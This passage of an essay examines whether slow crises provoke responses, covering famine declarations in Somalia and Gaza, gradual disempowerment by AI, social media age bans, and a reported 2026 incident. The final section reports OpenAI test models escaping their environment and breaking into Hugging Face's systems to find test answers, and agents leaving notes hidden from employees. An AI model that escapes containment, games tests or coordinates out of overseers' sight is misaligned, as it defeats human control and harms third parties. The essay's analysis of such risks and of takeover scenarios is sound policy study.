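| November 26, 2010 | Poor rains are having their first effects |
| January 26, 2011 | Crops have failed and water is very short |
| March 21, 2011 | Extreme food shortages are likely because of drought and lack of aid |
| May 6, 2011 | The April rains have been poor as well |
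| June 20, 2011 | Food prices have reached a record |
| July 20, 2011 | The UN declares famine in two areas |
| August 3 and September 5, 2011 | Famine has reached more areas, including camps in Mogadishu |
| February 3, 2012 | The UN declares that the famine is over |

Aid followed the declaration, not the warnings. Donors committed or paid $93.5 million in the four months before July 2011 and $1,028 million in the four months that began with July, according to Maxwell, Day and Hailey (2023), in *Do Famine Declarations Really Lead to Increased Funding?*

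By then many people had died. Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, used 205 surveys and a statistical model to estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths that would not have occurred without the emergency. Their best estimate was 258,000 between October 2010 and April 2012, about half of them children under five. Their lowest estimate, using other assumptions about the normal death rate, was 143,000. Excess deaths began to rise in October 2010, nine months before the declaration.

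Global Issues' *Another Somalian Famine* (2017) puts the deaths before the declaration at about 120,000, nearly half the total. This figure comes from a secondary source, but it roughly fits the monthly estimates. Checchi and Robinson found more than 20,000 excess deaths a month from May 2011, and FEWS NET (2013) put the peak at about 30,000. At those rates, 53,000 to 80,000 people would have died between the start of May and July 20. The remaining deaths would have occurred over the previous seven months, at about 6,000 to 10,000 a month.

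The declaration was not the only reason aid rose. American counter-terrorism law had exposed aid workers to prosecution if supplies reached al-Shabaab, the armed group that controlled most of the south, and officials happened to agree on a way around this at about the same time. Lack of money was also only one obstacle. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) had pulled out of the region in January 2010 after attacks on its staff and reports that armed groups were taking its food, and al-Shabaab then banned it from returning. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) argues that the warnings were good enough and that politics prevented a response. Aid agencies did not ask donors for more before July because they thought donors would refuse.

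It is also unclear how many lives the late aid saved. According to *Facing famine*, the evidence suggests that deaths had already peaked when the UN declared the famine. Deaths fell quickly in late 2011, but the rains had also returned, food prices had dropped and epidemics had subsided. Checchi and Robinson could not separate the effects of these changes from those of the aid.

### Funding after later verdicts

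Many aid workers and journalists concluded from Somalia that a declaration releases money. Maxwell and colleagues checked this against 16 famine declarations, warnings and similar findings between 2011 and 2022. Funding rose after seven of them and fell after nine. These seven show the range:

| Country and date | Verdict | Four months before ($ million) | Four months after ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
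| Somalia, July 2011 | Famine | 94 | 1,028 |
| Somalia, January 2017 | Famine projected | 202 | 570 |
| South Sudan, February 2017 | Famine | 343 | 495 |
| South Sudan, December 2020 | Famine likely | 249 | 197 |
| Madagascar, July 2021 | Risk of famine | 70 | 47 |
| Yemen, March 2022 | Some people in Phase 5, but no famine | 342 | 950 |
| Somalia, April 2022 | Risk of famine | 366 | 1,107 |

The two later increases in Somalia followed warnings, and the country escaped famine both times, partly because donors had kept some money in reserve. But donors there may have been trying to avoid a repeat of 2011. Outside Somalia, funding nearly tripled only in Yemen, where the total for 2022 was about the same as for 2021, so the money may just have arrived at a different time of year. The figures also cover whole countries, so they miss any money that agencies moved within a country to its worst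 district. Donors usually fix most of their budgets well in advance, so four months may be too short to detect a response. The comparison is good evidence that a declaration does not reliably bring new money, but it can't show how much money would have come without one.

### The Gaza determination

On August 22, 2025, the IPC declared a famine in Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City, and projected that it would spread south by the end of September. Israel denied that there was a famine and called the report biased, according to This Was News' *News on August 22, 2025* (2025).

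Part of the dispute was about measurement. Analysts could not carry out ordinary surveys during the war, so they relied on children's upper-arm measurements, for which the famine threshold is 15% instead of 30%. The committee also inferred from incomplete records that the death rate had passed its threshold. IPC rules allowed both methods, but critics could say that nobody had directly shown that Gaza met the usual tests.

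More food came in after a ceasefire in October, and in December the IPC found no area of Gaza in famine. In July 2026 the IPC reported that more than 1.2 million people there faced severe food insecurity, and COGAT, the Israeli military body that oversees aid, rejected the IPC's methods (Halabi, 2026, *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?*). A month later, *New UNICEF-Led Data Undermines Claims of Gaza Famine* (Reingold, 2026) described newer and more rigorous data that had started a debate over whether the 2025 declaration was correct. Better data can help settle what happened, but the committee could not have waited a year for them and still warned people in time.

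The determination had no agreed consequence either. Israel controlled what entered Gaza, so donors could not end the shortage just by paying for more food. The Israeli government was best placed to act on the determination but did not accept it.

### What a declared line needs

A declared threshold can replace a triggering event only if people accept the indicator, trust whoever measures it and have agreed in advance what happens when the threshold is crossed. The system for declaring famine does fairly well on the first condition, less well on the second and badly on the third.

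The three tests are public and numerical, which makes a verdict hard to dismiss as opinion. But one of them counts deaths, so an area can't meet it until many people have died. The death rate required for famine also represents a much larger increase in some places than in others. In southern Somalia, where about 0.7 people in 10,000 normally died each day, it was roughly a threefold rise. In a young and healthy population with a normal rate of 0.1, it would be a twentyfold rise. According to Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul*, researchers writing in The Lancet similarly argue that the IPC's death rate was designed for rural Africa and can leave mass starvation in a middle-income city unclassified for a long time.

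Governments that expect an embarrassing finding can interfere with the measurement. Bailey's *Managing Famine Risk* reports that Ethiopia routinely revised down its estimates of its food aid needs. In 2005 Niger's president, Mamadou Tandja, refused to acknowledge a food crisis and said that his people looked well fed. Sudan's government suspended its participation in the IPC in December 2024, just before the Famine Review Committee found that famine had spread to five areas of the country. The committee published its findings anyway, which is a good reason to have one outside the government's control, though it still needs people on the ground to weigh children and count deaths.

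Seal and Bailey suggest funds that pay out automatically when an early warning reaches an agreed level, without a politician's approval. African Risk Capacity, an insurance scheme set up by the African Union, works roughly like this. It estimates damage from rainfall data and pays governments when the estimate passes a set point. Rain fails months before people starve, so using rainfall data also addresses the problem of late indicators.

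Automatic payment creates another problem, however, because rainfall is only a proxy for hunger. Malawi bought a policy before the drought of 2015–16. The scheme's model estimated that about 21,000 people were affected, too few for a payout, while the government and aid agencies counted about 6.5 million in need. The model had assumed that farmers grew a slower-ripening maize than most of them had planted. The insurer corrected this and paid about $8 million months later. Automatic payment removes political delay only if everyone accepts the indicator's mistakes. It also gives each side more reason to fight over the indicator, since who pays now depends on it.

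Any threshold for a declaration can also make suffering just below it easier to ignore. CARE International's *The mathematics of crisis* says that people often treat the lack of a declaration as an excuse not to act. In a population of one million, a death rate of 1.9 per 10,000 a day would mean 190 deaths daily without qualifying as a famine, while a district of 50,000 could qualify with as few as ten.

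Parts of Sudan are now close to meeting the criteria for famine. In October 2026, child malnutrition in two camps in South Darfur was above the famine threshold, according to IRC's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks*. Malnutrition is only one of the three tests for famine. IPC's *SUDAN* (2026), an alert issued the same month, warned of worsening hunger and major funding shortfalls but did not classify any new area as in famine.

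Lowering the famine threshold would not solve this, because some people would always be just below the new one. Maxwell and colleagues also object that calling every emergency a famine would make it harder to direct scarce money to the worst places. A graduated response, with a set amount of help at each phase, would avoid a single threshold. The IPC already recommends action well before famine (Phase 5), but Checchi and Robinson found that in Somalia substantial help came only at Phase 5.

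### Indicators of human influence

Gradual disempowerment has no equivalent of the famine tests. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, propose things to measure in each part of society they think is at risk:

| Area | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | The share of national income that goes to workers; a separate share for AI; the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI; how much AI systems spend without supervision |
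| Culture | The share of widely consumed content made mainly by people; how common and how deep relationships with AI are |
| State | The complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can understand them; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security; how far democratic procedures still affect outcomes |

They do not say what level of any of these should cause alarm. They list the thresholds beyond which human influence is "critically compromised" as a question for research.

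Workers' share of income is the easiest indicator to use, because statistical offices already publish it and, as Kulveit and colleagues note, it has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. But it can change for reasons other than AI. By one official American measure, it fell several percentage points between 2000 and the early 2010s, before companies had AI that could replace many workers. It could also fail to show the problem if people kept their salaries while AI made the decisions.

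The fraction of decisions made by AI is closer to what matters but much harder to define. If a manager approves 200 AI recommendations a day and rejects none, one analyst might count 200 human decisions and another none. Complex legislation is a weak sign too, since legislators wrote laws that few citizens could follow long before AI.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimates that by late 2024 AI had written or modified up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases and about 14% in UN press releases. The estimate is based on changes in word use, which don't show whether a person decided what the text should say. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that businesses using its models through its programming interface handed over whole tasks in 77% of uses, instead of working through them with the AI. This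 figure measures delegation more directly, but it covers only one company's customers, and a person may still have chosen the task and checked the result.

The second figure also shows how hard it is to find an independent measurer. AI companies and their customers hold most of the data on what AI systems decide and spend, and they could lose money if a high number led to restrictions. A government could require them to report this data, as some require factories to report pollution, but governments that rely on AI would also have a stake in the result.

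None of these numbers yet triggers an automatic response. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they do not tie either policy to a measured threshold. A legislature could, for example, pass a tax that rises whenever workers' share of income falls below a set figure. Companies would then have a reason to disguise AI's work as human work, and a country that adopted the tax alone might lose business to other countries.

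A late verdict would also do more damage here than in a famine. Outside donors can still send food after a famine begins, if they can get it in. If people everywhere were losing influence over their governments and economies, there would be no outside donors, and people would need the influence they were losing to enforce the agreed response. The line would therefore have to be set early, while the measured loss was still small and easy to dispute.

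## Would gradual disempowerment by AI ever provoke a response?

Kulveit and colleagues expect the changes that reduce people's influence to weaken their ability to resist as well. They therefore answer "Not necessarily" to the obvious objection that people would surely notice what was happening and work together to stop it.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures provide much of what people want. The first is deliberate pressure, such as voting, strikes and boycotts. The second, which they consider more important, is that none of these systems can work without people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they like, so other companies have a reason to make those things. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that the police might refuse an order. A harmful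 ideology can spread widely, but it tends to die out if it ruins the communities that believe in it.

This second protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. The closest example they give is the rentier state, a country whose government gets most of its income from a source such as oil and depends less on taxing its citizens. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and has less need to listen to anyone else.

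AI could remove this dependence in small steps, even if no AI system is trying to gain power. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers may decide faster and more cheaply than a rival that waits for a manager. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, but face few such requirements for software. The change speeds up further because students and companies stop investing in skills they think AI will soon have.

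Governments might intervene if the economy stopped serving people, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that profit from replacing workers could also influence governments, by spending the money on lobbying and advertising as the tobacco industry did. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income, citizens would rely on its goodwill for their living. The government would also lose one of its main reasons to listen to them, because it would no longer depend on them for revenue.

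### Getting richer while losing control

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or grow richer but have less and less control over what happens. For example, elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to recommend laws, write them and explain existing ones. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

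They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, yet their cultures have little influence in the countries around them.

A made-up example shows how wealth and control can move in opposite directions. Suppose an economy grows by 10% a year. At first people control all the spending in it, but each year their share shrinks by a twentieth:

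| Year | Size of the economy | Share people control | What people have to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 60% | 1.6 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 28% | 3.0 |
| 50 | 117 | 8% | 9.0 |

After 50 years, people are nine times as rich but control only a thirteenth of the economy. This result depends on fast growth. If the economy grew by 3% a year and people's share of it fell at the same rate as before, they would have about 2% less to spend each year, and their disempowerment would become absolute rather than just relative.

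Not every loss of control is a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also describes a scenario in which people remain numerous and prosperous but lose their influence. It counts this as permanent disempowerment only if they have no realistic way to regain that influence. By that standard, a city that lets AI run its water supply has lost nothing important as long as its residents can still change the arrangement.

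### The argument that no response would come

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion several years earlier, through a different argument, in *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano argued that AI would make it much easier to pursue goals we can measure than goals we actually care about. A police force that wanted fewer complaints, for example, could get them by hiding its failures. People would fix such problems for a while, until the whole system became too complicated for them to understand. Christiano wrote that "there may not be any discrete point where consensus recognizes" that things have gone wrong.

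Together with the research on other slow threats, these two accounts suggest an argument that people would never mobilize against gradual disempowerment:

1. No single event marks the loss.
2. Rising prosperity and moving baselines hide it.
3. It follows from local incentives, so nobody is to blame.
4. Forgoing AI is costly while rivals use it.
5. The means of response, such as labour, votes, protest and shared information, weaken as the process goes on.

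Kulveit and colleagues state the first, fourth and fifth premises and half of each of the others. They say that prosperity could mask the shift in power, but they do not discuss moving baselines. They also say that people and institutions could cause the shift just by following their incentives, but they do not conclude that nobody would be to blame. Christiano states the first and fourth premises and expects people to get richer for a while.

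Neither work rules out a response. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene, although they say nobody has a plausible plan for doing so. In the discussion below the post, Christiano said people would most likely solve the technical problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The five-premise argument is therefore more pessimistic than either of its main sources.

### Sudden shocks in a slow process

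A gradual process can still produce sudden events. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single culprit and no defining event, yet its historical precedent is a sudden market crash. On May 6, 2010, leading American share indexes plunged and recovered in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion. One very large sell order had set off a wave of selling by high-speed trading programs, which investors had adopted over many years.

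Regulators responded quickly. By June 10 the Securities and Exchange Commission had approved rules that paused trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10% within five minutes. The rules made such a crash less dangerous but left automated trading in place. That may well have been the right decision, but it shows that an event can draw attention to a fault in an automated system without making anyone reconsider the automation.

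Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment includes an abrupt change. In a simplified model of wages, pay rises at first as AI takes over some tasks, then collapses before AI can do all of them. Millions of people would notice that collapse, even if they had missed other changes.

Christiano also expects AI systems to fail dramatically from time to time, such as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. But societies may not pay for expensive precautions until they get a clear warning, and if they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized failure that could warn them. Hospitals create the same problem when they contain each outbreak of resistant bacteria.

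Loss of control over armed forces might stay hidden for longer than a fall in wages. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could decline too subtly to detect until people have already given up their authority. Christiano imagines military leaders discovering this when they issue an order and nothing happens. They would be alarmed, but any emergency order they gave might fail in the same way.

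In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a single decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden AI takeover, with an accumulation of smaller disruptions that weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse." Her central idea is that the triggering event comes too late. In her scenario for 2040, fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society sometimes recovers a little but grows more fragile overall, until a modest shock can bring it down.

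The collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario could easily meet Birkland's conditions for a potential focusing event, but few working institutions would be left to respond to it. However, the scenario concerns fragility more than lost influence, and a society could be fragile even with people fully in charge. It also includes many earlier shocks, such as mass unemployment and attacks on power grids. These would be major news, so the scenario needs some further reason why people fail to respond to them.

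The slow phase might also be short. In the discussion of Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that a world halfway to losing control would be unstable. If people still had AI that mostly did what they wanted, they would use it to build better AI and undo much of the damage. If they could no longer do that, they would soon lose nearly all their remaining control. Christiano agreed that the slow phase could look brief to an onlooker, perhaps a year or so. A moving baseline would be less able to hide such a fast loss, since speed causes alarm in the simple model, but people would also have very little time to act.

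### What prosperity could hide

Prosperity can hide a loss of influence only from people who share in it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people might share in it by owning capital or receiving government payments. Someone who loses a job and has neither will notice at once, however fast the economy grows. Even with generous payments, many people would probably miss their work or standing.

A decline in collective influence is much easier to miss. Nobody directly experiences the share of spending that people control. Suppose newspapers reported it every year, and people's baseline moved a fifth of the way toward the current level each year. In the example above, the loss they perceived would peak at 17 percentage points in the ninth year and then shrink, although the actual loss would reach 92 points by year 50.

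The early stages may not put many people out of work either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. Suppose an analyst who uses an assistant writes twice as many reports and gets a raise, but lets the assistant decide what most of them recommend. The analyst has lost some influence but has no reason to complain. If teams like this outperform people who work alone, a growing share of important work could stop reflecting what people value while employment stays high.

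Official figures might not help people notice gradual disempowerment. Christiano points out that appearing prosperous is an easily measured goal, so AI systems might learn to produce good economic statistics whether or not life was improving.

Prosperity is therefore a good explanation of why people might overlook relative disempowerment, but a poor one of why they would overlook absolute disempowerment, because people who can't afford food or heating know it.

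### Whom people would blame

People can blame someone for a harm even when they are wrong about its cause. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes this point about layoffs in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a detailed critique of gradual scenarios. Jedlička argues that whom the public holds responsible for a company's layoffs matters more than whether AI really caused them.

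AI is also an easier target than antimicrobial resistance, because a handful of well-known companies develop the most advanced systems. In Stone's terms, critics could present the loss of influence as an intentional or negligent act by those companies, even if each customer freely chose to use their products. People can also demand action from a government that didn't cause the problem, as they did after earthquakes.

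The claim that there would be nobody to blame is therefore the weakest of the five. A better version is that people might blame someone whose punishment would change little. A court could make one company pay for a harmful product, while its customers moved to a competitor and delegated as much to AI as before. If voters mainly blamed foreign competition for lost jobs, their government might help its own companies adopt AI faster.

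### The cost of holding back

Kulveit and colleagues expect the limits they propose, such as mandatory human oversight, to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value companies lose by following a rule, the more they gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt such limits, the strongest economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. Christiano likewise expects that states which "put on the brakes" would soon fall behind economically and militarily.

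A simple game shows why two countries might both hand major decisions over to AI, even though each would be better off if both kept people in charge. If both keep people in charge, each gets a payoff of 3. If both hand decisions over, each gets 2. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other country does, each does better by handing decisions over, so both end up with 2 instead of 3. A treaty might help by committing both to keep people in charge.

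Now suppose that countries that keep people in charge restrict trade with any country that does not, lowering that country's payoff by 2. A country that handed over control alone would then get only 2, so each country would do better to keep people in charge as long as the other did. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules worked in a similar way. But if both countries have already handed over control, neither gains by going back alone, because its payoff would fall from 2 to 0. The penalty also works only while other countries need to trade with the countries that impose it. Such an agreement would therefore be much easier to reach early.

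The game assumes that countries want the same things and face the same costs, which is one of the assumptions Jedlička criticizes. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, and Jedlička expects their paths to keep diverging. This could help people notice that they had lost influence, because they could compare themselves with a country where people had kept it. Countries would still be under pressure to compete, though, and that country would be under the most pressure.

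A country could also keep using AI for some tasks and reserve others for people. For example, it could let AI design medicines but not draft laws or command weapons. The loss would then depend on how much worse people were than AI at the reserved tasks. That loss may be small today, but it would grow as AI improved.

### Would people still have the means to act?

Kulveit and colleagues expect the main means of resistance to weaken one after another. A strike does little harm to an employer who can use AI instead. A government that can predict unrest through mass surveillance can break up a protest before it grows. A government that relies on automated police does not have to worry that they will refuse to act. Kasirzadeh describes a loop in which people resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it.

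Workers can still win limits on AI, as Hollywood writers did in 2023 after striking for 148 days. Their agreement barred studios from requiring them to use AI or treating its output as a writer's work. Jedlička cites the strike as an early sign of resistance, and notes that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and may be better at organizing than the workers earlier machines replaced. But the strike worked because the studios still needed writers, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict, and a similar strike might fail once studios no longer needed them.

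The best reason to doubt this premise is that people can have political power without being economically necessary. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. The evidence from oil states is mixed. Norway became rich from oil after 1969 and remained one of the most democratic countries, probably because its institutions were already strong. In a 2011 study that followed countries over long periods, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian.

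These examples show that a government can go on serving people it doesn't need for revenue, but not that it would do so if it needed no people at all. Norway still relies on human officials, judges and soldiers, and retired people usually have working relatives who also vote. No government has ever been able to fill all these roles without people, so no historical case tests this directly.

People have most of these means of resistance today and would keep many of them during the early stages. Hungarian voters were able to remove their government after 16 years of democratic backsliding because their votes still counted. So weakened resistance explains why a late response might fail, but not why people wouldn't respond early.

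### Conflict before the loss

More broadly, Jedlička objects that Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh describe only the feedback that makes matters worse. Companies make money from AI, use the money to buy influence, and use the influence to clear the way for more AI. Social change usually also provokes opposition, which can slow or redirect the change. Jedlička thinks both accounts treat the public as passive in its own decline.

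This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts and protest and give reasons to expect them to weaken. But they say little about organized opposition in the years before those methods weaken. Jedlička imagines two political blocs forming, one of people whose income depends on AI, from its investors to the builders of its data centres, and the other of people who have lost work or independence because of it. Their conflict could end in redistribution, strict limits on AI, repression or violence, so Jedlička argues that forecasters should consider many branching paths instead of one smooth decline.

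People may also react to AI that does not exist yet. Even a sound bank fails if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Jedlička argues that widespread belief that superhuman AI is coming could also have large effects, though this prediction might defeat itself by provoking people to stop what they expect. Jedlička calls a reaction strong enough to redirect the development of AI a "social singularity". It would need only a shared expectation, not visible damage or a focusing event. Consumers in the 1970s also acted on a prediction when they gave up CFC sprays.

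The historical examples are less encouraging than the theory. The Luddites, English textile workers, destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812. The government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made breaking textile machines punishable by death. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts often didn't last, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades.

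Some past resistance has partly succeeded, however. In the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, farm workers in southern and eastern England destroyed hundreds of threshing machines. The government transported nearly 500 rioters to Australia. Yet the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale. The riots delayed mechanization, but English farmers eventually adopted it.

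Jedlička's critique makes it hard to believe that nobody would resist, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely any of the paths are, and allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out.

### Social media age limits

Several governments have recently acted against a slow digital harm without waiting for a disaster. In November 2024 Australia's parliament voted to stop children under 16 from having accounts on major social media platforms, and the law took effect on December 10, 2025. Platforms that don't take reasonable steps to keep these children out face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars.

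No single event explains the law. Dmytro Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that *The Anxious Generation* (2024), a bestseller by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, helped speed it up. Haidt linked a rise in mental illness among teenagers since about 2012 to the spread of smartphones and social media. Researchers still dispute how much of the rise social media caused. Parents also campaigned for the ban, including some whose children had died by suicide after online bullying. These deaths occurred separately over several years, so they were more like precursor events than a single focusing event.

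Other countries followed. On June 15, 2026, Britain announced plans for its own ban, according to ABC News' *The UK is banning children's social media use* (2026). In *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, Perrino (2026) found that by mid-October more than 60 countries were formally exploring limits, but only seven had bans in effect. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have ruled out or opposed a full ban. Malaysia postponed its ban from June 2026 to January 2027 after companies declined to check government identity documents as required.

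The early results in Australia were modest. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children and a parent of each. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* compares their answers from just before the ban with those from three months after it began:

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52% | 42% |
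| Used a restricted platform | 86% | 81% |
| Used social media at least daily | 61% | 58% |

About half of the children who kept their accounts said the platform had not yet checked their age. Social Media Today reports that platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, but a child can have accounts on several platforms and lose only some of them.

Attitudes may be changing faster than behaviour. After three months, fewer parents thought most of their child's friends had accounts, and fewer felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. Under a threshold model, this would matter, because a parent may be willing to refuse a child an account only if enough other parents do the same. About two-thirds of parents supported the ban both before and after it began.

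Age limits on social media are good evidence that governments can act on a slow harm without a single triggering event or an undisputed cause. Social media spread through billions of individual choices, many of them made by parents and children, but the law still put the responsibility on a few companies.

Age limits on social media are much weaker evidence that governments would act against gradual disempowerment. The adults who voted for these limits did not have to give up their own accounts. A country also loses little to its rivals if its 14-year-olds stop using Instagram, whereas it could lose a great deal if its companies and army stopped using AI. And social media had not taken away parents' ability to vote, campaign and be heard. Age limits therefore test the first three premises of the argument but barely test the last two.

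### Never, too late, or aimed at the wrong thing

The five premises do not all support the same conclusion. A process might never provoke a response, might provoke one only after people have lost the power to change course, or might provoke a timely response that does not address the cause.

People might never respond if relative disempowerment continued indefinitely, provided they kept getting richer and cared more about their comfort than about influence that few of them had ever felt they had. This is possible, but growth would have to keep outpacing the decline in their share, and those who controlled the gains would have to keep sharing them despite facing less and less pressure to do so. If either condition failed, people would face absolute disempowerment and notice the hardship, though the premises about costs and local incentives would still give them reasons to hesitate.

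The argument better supports the claim that a response would come too late. Prosperity and the absence of a clear event would then need to hide the loss only until strikes, votes and protests had stopped working. In Christiano's military example and Kasirzadeh's scenario, people recognize the danger, but only after it has become too hard to reverse. The weakness of this version is that nobody knows when that point would come. If it is many decades away, people have plenty of time to notice job losses, accidents and warnings from experts, but if the slow phase lasts only a year or two, even an alert society might not be able to pass a law in time.

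A badly aimed response requires the fewest assumptions, because it could happen even if shocks are frequent, voters are angry and the culprits are obvious. Christiano expects "significant populist pushes for reform" that are mostly not well directed. The trading halts of 2010 show how a government can fix the fault that made the news without reducing the underlying dependence. Anger could even speed up disempowerment. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that when institutions chase whatever is most salient, human deliberation starts to look slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to AI. Officials then lose the skills to make those decisions, and soon nobody can effectively challenge the results. The paper does not test this theory, which is about future governments, but one can imagine a milder case today if voters furious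 about delays at a benefits office persuaded the government to replace its staff with AI.

A poorly aimed response can still help, but only if it leaves people with more power to act the next time. Safety rules written after an accident might require companies to keep records of what their AI systems decide, which would make a later loss of human influence easier to measure. A strike over pay could leave behind a union able to fight over control.

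## What the AI incidents of 2026 did and did not set off

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models were looking for the answers to the test. Some security experts had expected governments to act on AI only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", and Kahn and Forlini (2026) asked in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* whether this incident was it. The months since are an early test of whether an AI accident can work as a focusing event and whether the attention it draws extends to slower harms.

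### How well the break-in fits Birkland's conditions

The break-in meets most of Birkland's conditions for a potential focusing event. It surprised the public and harmed a few identifiable companies. It did limited damage but, like the accident at Three Mile Island, suggested that something worse could happen.

It is less clear that the event was rare. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", but Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had escaped from test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. The British government's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during tests. Models may have behaved this way in the laboratory more often than the news reported. If reports keep coming, people may get used to them, as Americans may have done with hurricanes.

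For months before the break-in, OpenAI's agents had worked together and left each other notes that the company's employees did not know about, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). In that respect, the break-in resembled a creeping crisis inside one company.

The public and policymakers learned of the event at about the same time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible. But OpenAI had some time to prepare an explanation before its announcement.

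### A dangerous machine or a careless company

People agreed that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face but disagreed about what had gone wrong. The law professor Kate Klonick describes three reactions that spread within days. Enthusiasts were impressed that the models could do it. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction were just as impressed, and took the break-in as proof of the danger. Many security specialists blamed OpenAI for reducing the models' safeguards for the test and failing to contain the models.

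In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) sides with the security specialists. OpenAI's announcement emphasized its models' capabilities, so the apology also served as an advertisement while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Klonick borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its own products. Such criticism can promote a product even when the critics are sincere.

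The explanation people choose affects who is to blame and what the remedy should be. In Stone's terms, a machine that runs amok is an accident, while a badly built test environment is carelessness. A "kill switch" that can shut down AI systems makes sense if the main problem is an uncontrollable machine. Klonick prefers mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies test their models, and liability for harm to others.

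These remedies conflict less than Klonick suggests, because a company can be careless with a machine that is also dangerous. The kill-switch bill in Congress would also require large AI companies to report safety incidents. Klonick does not accuse OpenAI of staging the break-in, and wrote before the company announced long delays to its research. A wish for publicity could explain the tone of OpenAI's announcement, but it explains the delays poorly.

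### What followed

Many things happened after the break-in, but only some of them happened because of it:

| Date in 2026 | Development | Link to the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Two members of the House present the AI Kill Switch Act | Direct |
| July 28 | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Mostly timing |
| July 31 | Campaign groups ask Congress to investigate | Direct |
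| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks | One of two stated causes |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley plans an investigation | Direct |
| September | Three senators negotiate an AI safety bill | Mainly a response to a researcher's resignation |
| September | Heads of AI companies call for a slowdown | Came afterwards, amid wider fears of losing control |
| September 29 | Companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | Came afterwards |
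| November 3 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Came afterwards |

The direct responses came mostly from Congress and campaigners. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran presented their bill, which includes penalties of up to $20 million a day. Dozens of organizations signed Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), which called the break-in a "historic inflection point". Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the break-in, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

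The kill switch was the kind of ready-made solution that Kingdon described. Two years earlier, California's governor had vetoed a bill that would have required one.

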